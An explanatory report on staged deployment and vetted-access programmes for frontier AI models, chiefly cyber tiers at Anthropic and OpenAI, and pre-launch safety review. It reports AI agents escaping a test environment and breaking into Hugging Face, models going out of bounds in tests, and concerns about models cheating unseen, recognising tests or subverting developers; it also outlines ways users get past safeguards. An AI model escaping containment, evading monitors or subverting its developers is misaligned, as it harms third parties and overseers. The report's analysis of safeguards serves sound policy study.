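# Private beta access and staged deployment of frontier AI systems: how they work and whether they reduce harm

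## What restricted access and staged deployment are meant to do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same skill could help defenders repair such flaws or attackers exploit them.

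Restricted access means that a developer lets only some people use a model. Staged deployment means that the developer widens access in steps, with each step depending on what it learned from the previous one or on whether protective measures are ready. The practice goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI released the text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. It has since become part of company policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. All twelve provided for "deployment mitigations", which include limits on access as well as changes to the model itself, and nine set conditions under which the company would halt a planned deployment. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview even though, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model, its own policy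 did not require it to.

### Models, releases and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a wider definition that also covers specialised models and the agents and robots that run on them.

A developer's control over a model after release depends on whether it has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can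 monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and retire the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy. Whoever downloads the model can also alter it, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report that favours open-weight release where it is safe, accepts that such release is permanent and proposes tying each release to concrete, testable safety criteria. Most of what follows therefore concerns models that stay on the developer's servers.

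A private beta is a period in which only invited or approved users may use a model or product. It is often the first step of a staged deployment, though a developer may stop there. Vetted access is a more formal version in which users apply and the developer checks who they are and what they want the model for.

Safeguards are measures that stop or detect misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions or answers, and monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Each can fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) that users can get past trained refusals by rephrasing a request, and past some classifiers by splitting it into harmless-looking parts or spreading the parts over several accounts. Developers therefore use several safeguards at once, and restricted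 access can be one of them.

Developers use red teaming to find such weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The developer usually publishes the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long, and it was the first the company had published for a model without putting that model on general sale.

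Restriction has become most common for models with strong cyber skills, so three terms from computer security come up often. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working method of using it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw, and it protects only those who install it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to that machine. The maintainers have since patched it. Such skills are "dual-use", meaning they serve protection and attack equally well.

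### The four things a developer can vary

A developer's most visible choice is whom to admit. It can invite organisations by name, take applications, or admit only users in certain countries or professions. These rules all depend on identity checks. The Frontier Model Forum suggests making it hard for one person to open several accounts, and asking users with special permissions to meet security standards so that outsiders cannot reach the model through them.

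A developer can also vary which capabilities and safeguards each user gets. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the clearest case, in which Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences. On one benchmark of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. An access tier sets which model and safeguards a user gets, and Anthropic has had three tiers for security professionals since October 2026. Contracts can restrict use further. The first users of Mythos Preview, for example, agreed to use it only for cybersecurity.

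Developers can also limit how much each person uses a system. Irene Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes a common technique called the "token bucket", in which each user has an allowance that refills at a set rate and must wait once it runs out. This limits how many harmful outputs one account can produce and protects the servers from overload. The developer can raise the allowance for users whose applications it has cleared as safe. Prices also limit use, whether or not the developer intends them to.

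The last variable is when access widens. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order: a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring, then verified commercial customers, then researchers with suitable credentials, and finally the public. Anthropic's own staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before the announcement. The company later added roughly 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, and after that opened applications to security teams and life scientists. It did not tie general access to a date, saying that it first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try these out on a less risky model. A stage can therefore be a trial of the safeguards on a weaker model rather than a release of the same model to more users.

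These choices can substitute for one another. Fable has many users and strict safeguards, while Mythos has few users and looser safeguards. Describing a model only as "released" or "not released" leaves out most of this information.

### Between fully closed and fully open

Solaiman's paper was an early attempt to replace that question with a scale. From a survey of systems announced between 2018 and 2022, she set out six levels of access:

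1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system, or perhaps even knows that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged release: access grows over a period that the developer uses for monitoring and research.
3. Hosted access: people use the model through an interface such as a chat page.
4. Cloud-based or API access: outside software can query the model, and sometimes users can adapt it.
5. Downloadable: people can take a copy of the model, though other parts, such as the training data, may stay private.
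6. Fully open: every component is available.

Releasing a system more openly makes outside audit and research easier but makes its risks harder to control. According to Solaiman, closed systems also concentrate power in the few companies able to build them.

A private beta spans more than one level, because the second level describes timing while the third to fifth describe the channel through which people reach the model. Solaiman treats gated versus public access as a separate choice that a developer can make for any of those channels. In her terms, a private beta is gated access to a hosted model or an API, usually as an early step of a gradual release. The channel matters because a developer can revoke an account on its own servers, but Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloads, since approved users can pass the files on.

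Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, gave a rationale for the middle of this scale in *Structured access* (2022). He proposed that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with their systems instead of handing out copies. The aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading widely while still letting people use the safe ones. To do this, the developer must restrict how people use the system and prevent them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Rules of use without technical control would not prevent this, since anyone with a copy could ignore them.

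Shevlane's example was GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, he explains that OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, banned uses such as targeted political advertising, and could cut off customers who broke the rules. Researchers could still study the model through the API. He thought it was a weakness that OpenAI alone decided which uses to permit, and suggested that a neutral third party might take over those decisions. Toh and Jain go further and want regulators or a standards body to run the tiers. Under either proposal, someone other than the seller would set the four variables.

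### Five ways in which restriction could reduce harm

The case for restricting access to a model rests on five possible benefits. Faults may appear while few people are using the model, and people likely to misuse it may be kept out. Defenders may get a head start, the developer may be able to withdraw access, and outsiders may get time to test the model. Each benefit depends on conditions that may not hold, and a programme can deliver one without the others.

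The oldest argument for restricting access at first, and the one closest to ordinary product testing, is that it helps developers find faults early. If a model gives dangerous advice in some unusual situation, it will harm fewer people with a thousand users than with a hundred million. But the early users must use the model in roughly the ways that later users will, and enough for rare problems to appear. A group of security engineers, for example, may reveal very little about how a model treats teenagers. The developer must then notice the problems and fix them before letting more people in. Solaiman uses Meta's language model Galactica to show how much a large group can find. Meta withdrew its public demonstration within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. A small trial would have exposed fewer people, but might have taken much longer to bring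 out the same complaints.

Keeping out misusers requires a small, carefully chosen group, which conflicts with the desire for a broad sample. The developer has to be able to tell likely misusers from legitimate applicants, and approved users must not share their access, deliberately or carelessly. Solaiman lists shared passwords and shared screens among the gaps that a developer cannot fully monitor, but still considers gating useful because it raises the effort required. If the public gets the same model with stronger safeguards, those safeguards also have to hold, or misusers can use the public version. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from November 2025, gives some reason for doubt, reporting that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time in tests. Excluding misusers also achieves little if an equally capable model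 is available elsewhere.

That last condition also sets the length of any head start, the time in which defenders have a capability and attackers do not. Defenders are meant to use this time to find and patch vulnerabilities before attackers have a comparable tool. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a patch and distribute it, and then the people who run the software have to install it. The right defenders must have access and enough staff to do all this, and news of unpatched flaws must not leak out. The time available may be short. In its announcement, Anthropic said that defending the world's software "might take years" and that it expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months. According to the same November 2025 update, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That general figure may not hold for cyber skills, but if it does, a head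 start of several years is unlikely, and the benefits of restriction would have to come early, in the most important software.

Withdrawal is meant to address the Collingridge dilemma, which is that by the time the effects of a technology are clear, they are already hard to reverse. Shevlane argues that a developer who keeps control of a model can avoid this, because it can narrow or end access once harm appears. Developers can take a hosted model offline. Anthropic at one point made Claude Mythos 5 unavailable, and restored it for a set of US organisations after the US government had lifted export controls. Using withdrawal against misuse is harder, because the weights must not have leaked, the developer must notice the harm in time, and it must be willing to cut off paying customers. Noticing harm takes monitoring, so Anthropic by default keeps data from users of its Mythos models for 30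 days. Yet the Frontier Model Forum accepts that detailed monitoring may be unsuitable where users handle classified or sensitive material, so some of the most trusted users may also be the least monitored. Even when a developer does withdraw access, this only prevents further use of the model, and an attacker who already has a working exploit keeps it.

Time for outside testing matters because a developer's own staff can miss problems. The Frontier Model Forum itself warns that internal teams may have blind spots caused by their organisation's biases. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies, who tested it for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. How much testers learn depends on their access. Many developers give them at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, for instance through higher request limits, because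 a weaker test would make the safeguards look better than they are. Shevlane would like researchers to have special logins and versions of the model saved earlier in its training. Testers also need enough time, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. Above all, the developer has to be ready to delay or change the release if the results are bad. If it has already fixed the launch date, testers have little chance of preventing the dangers they document.

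## How vetted-access programmes work

A penetration-testing firm attacks its clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Criminals would ask an AI model for much of the same help, so public models refuse many of the firm's requests. In one example OpenAI published, a user asked GPT-5.5, one of the company's earlier models, for a working exploit of a published vulnerability to check that a patch had fixed it. Either the safeguards flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk or the model declined. By August 2026, many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

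Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for vetted users. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program took its present form in October 2026. It combines Project Glasswing with an older scheme that had relaxed the safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI called "an identity and trust-based framework". It is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August 2026.

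The argument for giving defenders more than everyone else predates both programmes. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", in which developers decide who gets a cyber capability so as to tilt the balance towards defence. They described three approaches, each stricter than the last:

- Promote access: for capabilities that carry little risk, the developer encourages wide use, especially by defenders.
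- Manage access: for riskier capabilities, it controls who can use them and how.
- Deny by default: for the most dangerous capabilities, it refuses everyone except a few trusted defenders.

Ee and colleagues wanted some defenders to have access even under the strictest approach, because attackers will probably get similar capabilities eventually and defenders need to prepare. OpenAI similarly argues that criminal groups will adopt whatever tools they can get, so trusted defenders should have better ones sooner. This works only if the developer can tell defenders from attackers, which is the purpose of the application process.

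### Choosing a tier

Suppose the firm has a dozen testers and wants a model that can find flaws in clients' systems and write exploits to prove the flaws are real. The table shows what it could apply for in late 2026, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's equivalent.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Models and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models; no default limit on users |
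| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations only | Same models, fewer blocks; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only, after a review with the US government | Same models, fewest blocks; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models |
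| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, with a few individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on more models, plus models trained for cyber work |

The firm does offensive security work, so it needs Red Team Access from Anthropic or Daybreak Red from OpenAI. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Applicants must show that they have authority to test them, and must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access.

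Anthropic offers its strongest models in all three tiers and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI varies the models as well. A Blue user gets fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, a general model, but not on the more capable GPT-6 Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models. Blue users must choose between a stronger model with the public safeguards and a weaker one with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on extending the relaxed safeguards for Astra to Blue users.

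OpenAI has also become stricter about who can apply. In August it announced both tiers in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) and offered them to approved individuals and organisations. By November, individuals could apply only for Blue.

### Checking the applicant

The owner or administrator of the firm's account submits one application for the whole organisation. Anthropic asks for the firm's legal name, address and business registration number. The applicant needs a physical government-issued ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie.

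These checks show that the firm exists and that a real person is applying on its behalf, but not that the firm does penetration testing. Anthropic therefore asks for one of four further proofs in the firm's own name. The firm can show that it assigns catalogue numbers in the CVE system, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or that it was credited for a recent entry. It can instead show that it is a full member of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, or that it holds an accreditation for security testing, such as the one from the industry body CREST.

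A smaller firm that has none of these must supply more documents. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also send a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

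Someone who set up a fake company last month would struggle to meet these conditions. A patient and skilled attacker might manage it, since a firm needs only one recent CVE credit to meet the evidence requirement. Anthropic says, however, that meeting the requirement does not guarantee approval. As AI models make vulnerabilities easier to find, a CVE credit will probably become weaker evidence that a firm is established.

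OpenAI, which also reviewed applications for GPT-3, tells applicants less about what it expects. It may ask about the organisation, its security skills and its planned work. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

### Work for clients

Anthropic's approval covers only a firm's security work on its own systems and research it does independently of any client. A penetration-testing firm mainly tests clients' systems, so it needs a second approval before it can use the model for that work.

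The usual route is what Anthropic calls a managed service. The firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. To get approval, the firm must explain how the service runs, name a security contact and have a company officer sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, and it can remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

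Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that a malicious person with direct access to a model can try to steer it towards harmful uses, whereas someone who receives only a patch or a security alert cannot. For this reason, Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

OpenAI's rules are similar. Daybreak customers may test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but they may not share or resell their access. Security companies that want to build the models into services for others go through a separate partner programme. According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco.

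### Account security and stored data

An attacker can gain access by stealing an honest firm's account, so both companies require customers to protect their logins. Red Team Access requires firms to use a second sign-in step that a fake login page cannot capture, restrict outgoing network connections and carry out background checks. Their testers must work on devices the firm controls, from accounts on its own domain. Specialized Access adds malware protection on managed devices and a single company-wide login.

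The firm formally states that it complies with all this. Anthropic can enforce some of the rules through its own software. On its developer platform, for example, a Red Team workspace stays inactive until the firm has turned off API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect. It is harder for Anthropic to verify that the firm checked its employees' backgrounds.

OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a hardware security key, a small device they must have with them. Someone in another country who steals a user's password cannot copy the key. These users can no longer sign in with a password or with codes sent by email or text message, and anyone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account. OpenAI announced in August that the rule would apply from 1 September, and its guide later gave existing users until 1 October. Organisations follow separate rules.

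OpenAI also relies on legal attestations and on a policy that users must accept. The policy forbids breaking into systems without authorisation or going beyond what the owner has allowed. A criminal can sign a false attestation, but doing so gives OpenAI grounds to end access and exposes an identifiable company to legal action.

Both developers also want to keep records of what approved users do. Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme, except for internal work by organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. Data retention is awkward for a penetration-testing firm, because a third party would then hold conversations that may describe unpatched flaws in a client's systems. Anthropic plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control.

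Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI told members in the autumn that it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that their work would help to train models that competed with their own businesses. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's safety lead, said afterwards that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The original message had covered training and abuse prevention in one sentence. Monitored programmes need their users' trust, and this sort of confusion gives honest users a reason to stay away.

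### After approval

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand was causing delays in late 2026. Firms that qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait for a decision. Rejected firms can reapply after seven days.

After a firm is approved, an administrator must still assign the access to a particular workspace or role, and may add only people from the team named in the application. The limit is 75 users, including administrators, and a firm that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. In Daybreak, too, the relaxed safeguards stay off until someone turns them on. This limits the damage from careless use, since an employee writing an ordinary program does not need a model that will also write exploits.

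In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and attacks that overwhelm a service with traffic. In the Red Team tier, its systems still block actions such as deploying ransomware in real time, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

For everything else, the developers rely on monitoring. By default, Anthropic's programme requires that Anthropic staff can review warnings raised by automated systems. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock could not join because the cloud service does not yet support such reviews. Reviewers have difficulty telling an authorised attack from a criminal one, because both may use exactly the same techniques and the reviewers may never see the contract between the firm and its client that authorises the attack.

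Anthropic can restrict or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. The threat of losing access gives a firm whose business depends on the tool a strong reason to comply, but it does less to deter someone who joined to carry out a single attack.

### A further check for GPT-6 Cyber

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for vulnerability research. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. It had rated the predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, one level lower, at "High".

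A vetted-access programme can stage deployment among its own members. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers and required a separate approval. It planned to extend access to all Red customers over the following weeks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A firm that already had Red access might still have had to wait.

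OpenAI also added safeguards. By default, API requests must come from networks it has approved, so a stolen login is of little use elsewhere. It tightened identity and account checks, and it limits requests that could seriously harm critical infrastructure. Johnson reports that the system checks in with OpenAI more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

OpenAI was worried about the model as well as its users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code. A penetration tester needs a model that attacks only the systems the client has agreed to, so OpenAI included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In OpenAI's tests without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches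 GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in every run with the instructions.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and there had been little independent verification when the model came out. But they point to a risk that checks on applicants cannot remove, because an honest firm could still cause harm if the model attacked the wrong computer.

### One model in two forms

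Refusals trained into a model affect everyone who uses it, but a developer can turn classifiers off for particular accounts. The developer can therefore sell the same model in a public form and a restricted form.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models work this way. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart in April. Claude Fable 5, the public form of Claude Mythos 5, was the first such counterpart, and its safeguards blocked dual-use cyber work.

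The safeguards on the public version also block some legitimate work. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic calls them "conservative" and says that they block most cyber work and that it is trying to reduce false alarms during ordinary secure programming. The restricted version makes this easier to justify, because defenders whose work is blocked can apply to use it.

Since October, all three of Anthropic's tiers have included Mythos models, with safeguards that depend on the tier. A customer with Defense Access can use Mythos, but the safeguards block many more requests than they do for a customer with Specialized Access.

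Anthropic also offers Mythos 5 through Claude Security, a product that does not let users prompt the model freely. It uses the model to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws, each with a suggested fix that a person must approve. Many defenders only want their software repaired, and they can get that without being vetted for full access to the model.

Daybreak Blue removes the system-level safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI found that this was not enough for offensive work because the model still refuses many requests as a result of its training. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less often, and put it in the Red tier.

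### The same approach in biology

OpenAI also uses trusted access in biology. It offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, only to approved customers.

Approval in one field does not carry over to another. Anthropic's cyber programme changes only the cyber safeguards, so a penetration tester with Red Team Access still faces the usual blocks on biological questions. This is sensible because a record of finding software flaws is not evidence that someone can handle dangerous pathogens responsibly.

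The argument for giving defenders a head start is also weaker in biology. A software company can often patch a flaw in days and send the patch to every customer. Vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute, so a few months of early access may not give defenders enough time to prepare. The value of restricted access therefore depends more on keeping out people who would misuse the model.

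### What a tier changes

Both developers have measured how much more an approved user can do. Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges, five times each, and repeated the test with the safeguards of different tiers.

| Access | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
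| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

Without safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That is almost the same as its success rate in the Red Team tier, 68% (34 of 50 runs). The other 16 runs in that tier failed because the model could not do the task, not because anything stopped it.

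The results for Defense Access are more encouraging. The benchmark consists of attacks, which people in that tier are not supposed to carry out, and the safeguards stopped 92% of the runs. But all four runs that got through succeeded, so the safeguards seem to have been the only obstacle. Ten challenges are also a small sample, and a determined user might rephrase a request until it passed. The benchmark also does not measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate defensive work, though Anthropic warns approved users that they sometimes will.

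OpenAI measured how often its models answer advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login or gain higher privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for users with Daybreak Blue. In the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. The previous Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%, and security researchers had complained about its refusals.

Nearly all of the difference in answers to this kind of request comes from Red access rather than Blue. Blue access still helps with defensive tasks, which this test does not cover. The test also counts answers rather than successful attacks. On one hard exploit-writing benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber within the standard number of steps. Sol was already highly skilled, and on some tasks the Red model's main advantage was that it did not refuse them.

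OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber is also more skilled than Astra, outperforming it on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. On OpenAI's test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also completed 95% of the tasks in a benchmark called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused them all. Because Blue leaves Astra's standard safeguards in place, that result shows the effect of those safeguards but little about the two models' relative skill.

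Anthropic concluded from its own tests that it could make advanced cyber capabilities "safely available to a broader set of defenders", according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The results give some support to this for Defense Access, but for Red Team Access they show only that approved users can work without interruption. If a criminal had gained Red Team Access, the blocks would not have stopped any of the attacks in the benchmark.

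One of OpenAI's published examples illustrates the same point. The prompt is a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and reads Chrome's stored cookies, which can give someone access to another person's accounts, with no mention of a client or permission. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, both with the standard safeguards and with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. In the upper tiers, protection therefore depends mainly on vetting users beforehand and monitoring them afterwards.

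### How well the vetting works

Vetting can fail by admitting somewho intends harm or by turning away a genuine defender. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a rate for either error. Their guides explain what applicants must provide and, in Anthropic's case, how long a decision should take, but not how many applicants the companies approve, later remove for misuse, or refuse by mistake.

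Even a good vetting process could let someone dangerous through. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people and firms apply and ten of them intend harm. If the vetting catches nine of the ten and wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, one attacker gets in and about 500 defenders stay out. A stricter process might stop the last attacker but exclude hundreds more defenders. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how much damage one person could do with the model before anyone noticed.

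Developers already pay outsiders to attack their safeguards, and could test their vetting by asking them to submit false applications and counting how many are approved. Figures on how quickly staff detect misuse by approved users would also help, because monitoring has to catch whoever the vetting misses. Without such figures, outsiders can judge how demanding the requirements look but can't tell how often they work.

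## Review before launch, by developers, outside testers and governments

Before users are vetted for access to a restricted model, someone has to decide whether the model is fit to release, and in what form. The developer makes most of these decisions itself. In 2026 outside testers and the US government also took part, though the rules for both were still unsettled late in the year.

### OpenAI's three stages

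A new model goes through three stages, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests it in sandboxes, closed computing environments that limit what it can reach. In the second stage, internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. They can let it reach more of the internet, as well as the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same post. In the third stage, external deployment, people outside the company get the model.

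A private beta or vetted-access programme therefore comes at the start of the third stage. By then the company may already have been using the model internally, as Anthropic had with Mythos Preview for about six weeks.

OpenAI tests both the model and its safeguards at every stage, and the model needs a safety review before it can move to the next one. Early in training, nobody can be sure of the model's alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend, so OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Employees and customers can't do much with an isolated model, so OpenAI later relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Reviewers have to judge whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

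OpenAI measures a model's "monitorability" during training and again before deployment. This is how reliably monitors can spot mistakes and unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a monitor can catch it fairly easily, but if it cheats without mentioning it, the monitor has much less evidence.

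OpenAI's final decisions follow its policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds each for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

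At OpenAI, staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, reads both and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the company's *Preparedness Framework* allows them to reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

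Outsiders cannot easily tell how much power that committee has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, notes that the committee must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, and that it "supposedly" has the right to halt a release. The November account is also vague about the advisory group, saying only that decisions "may be reviewed" with it.

"Sufficiently minimize" leaves a lot to judgement too. Other developers' policies have the same basic parts as OpenAI's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes companies that set times for tests, try to draw out a model's full capabilities to avoid underestimating them, and name conditions for halting development. These companies also list limits on access among their measures, but this does not show that staged release reduces the risk enough. OpenAI's own staff judge whether it does, and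 the company wants to sell the model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is meant to make that judgement easier to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, describes one as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, based on evidence, of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. It has to state a claim and show how the evidence supports it, so readers don't have to work out for themselves what a list of test results means.

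An outside assessment that OpenAI announced in November gives an idea of what the claims might look like. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety risks, is to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess, which in plain terms are:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
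2. Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because the lack of observed subversion attempts by a model inside the company is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed an attempt.

OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In November it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. The Indian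 Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines did not cover internal or external deployment.

Several of the guidelines affect how far reviewers can trust the evidence. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it might behave well only for that reason, and set levels of recognition at which work must stop. The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its reasoning, since the model could then learn to write reasoning that earns higher scores. Developers should also keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

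### Releases that review changed

In August 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, a model in development, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It held back a significant number of Astra and cyber research projects until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue this work until it met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

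After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, explains that this means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even where defences are strong. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. It needed extra safeguards during development and on release, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

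Astra was still released after the review, but most users got it with safeguards that block advanced cyber requests. OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber, the version for advanced cyber work, to vetted customers.

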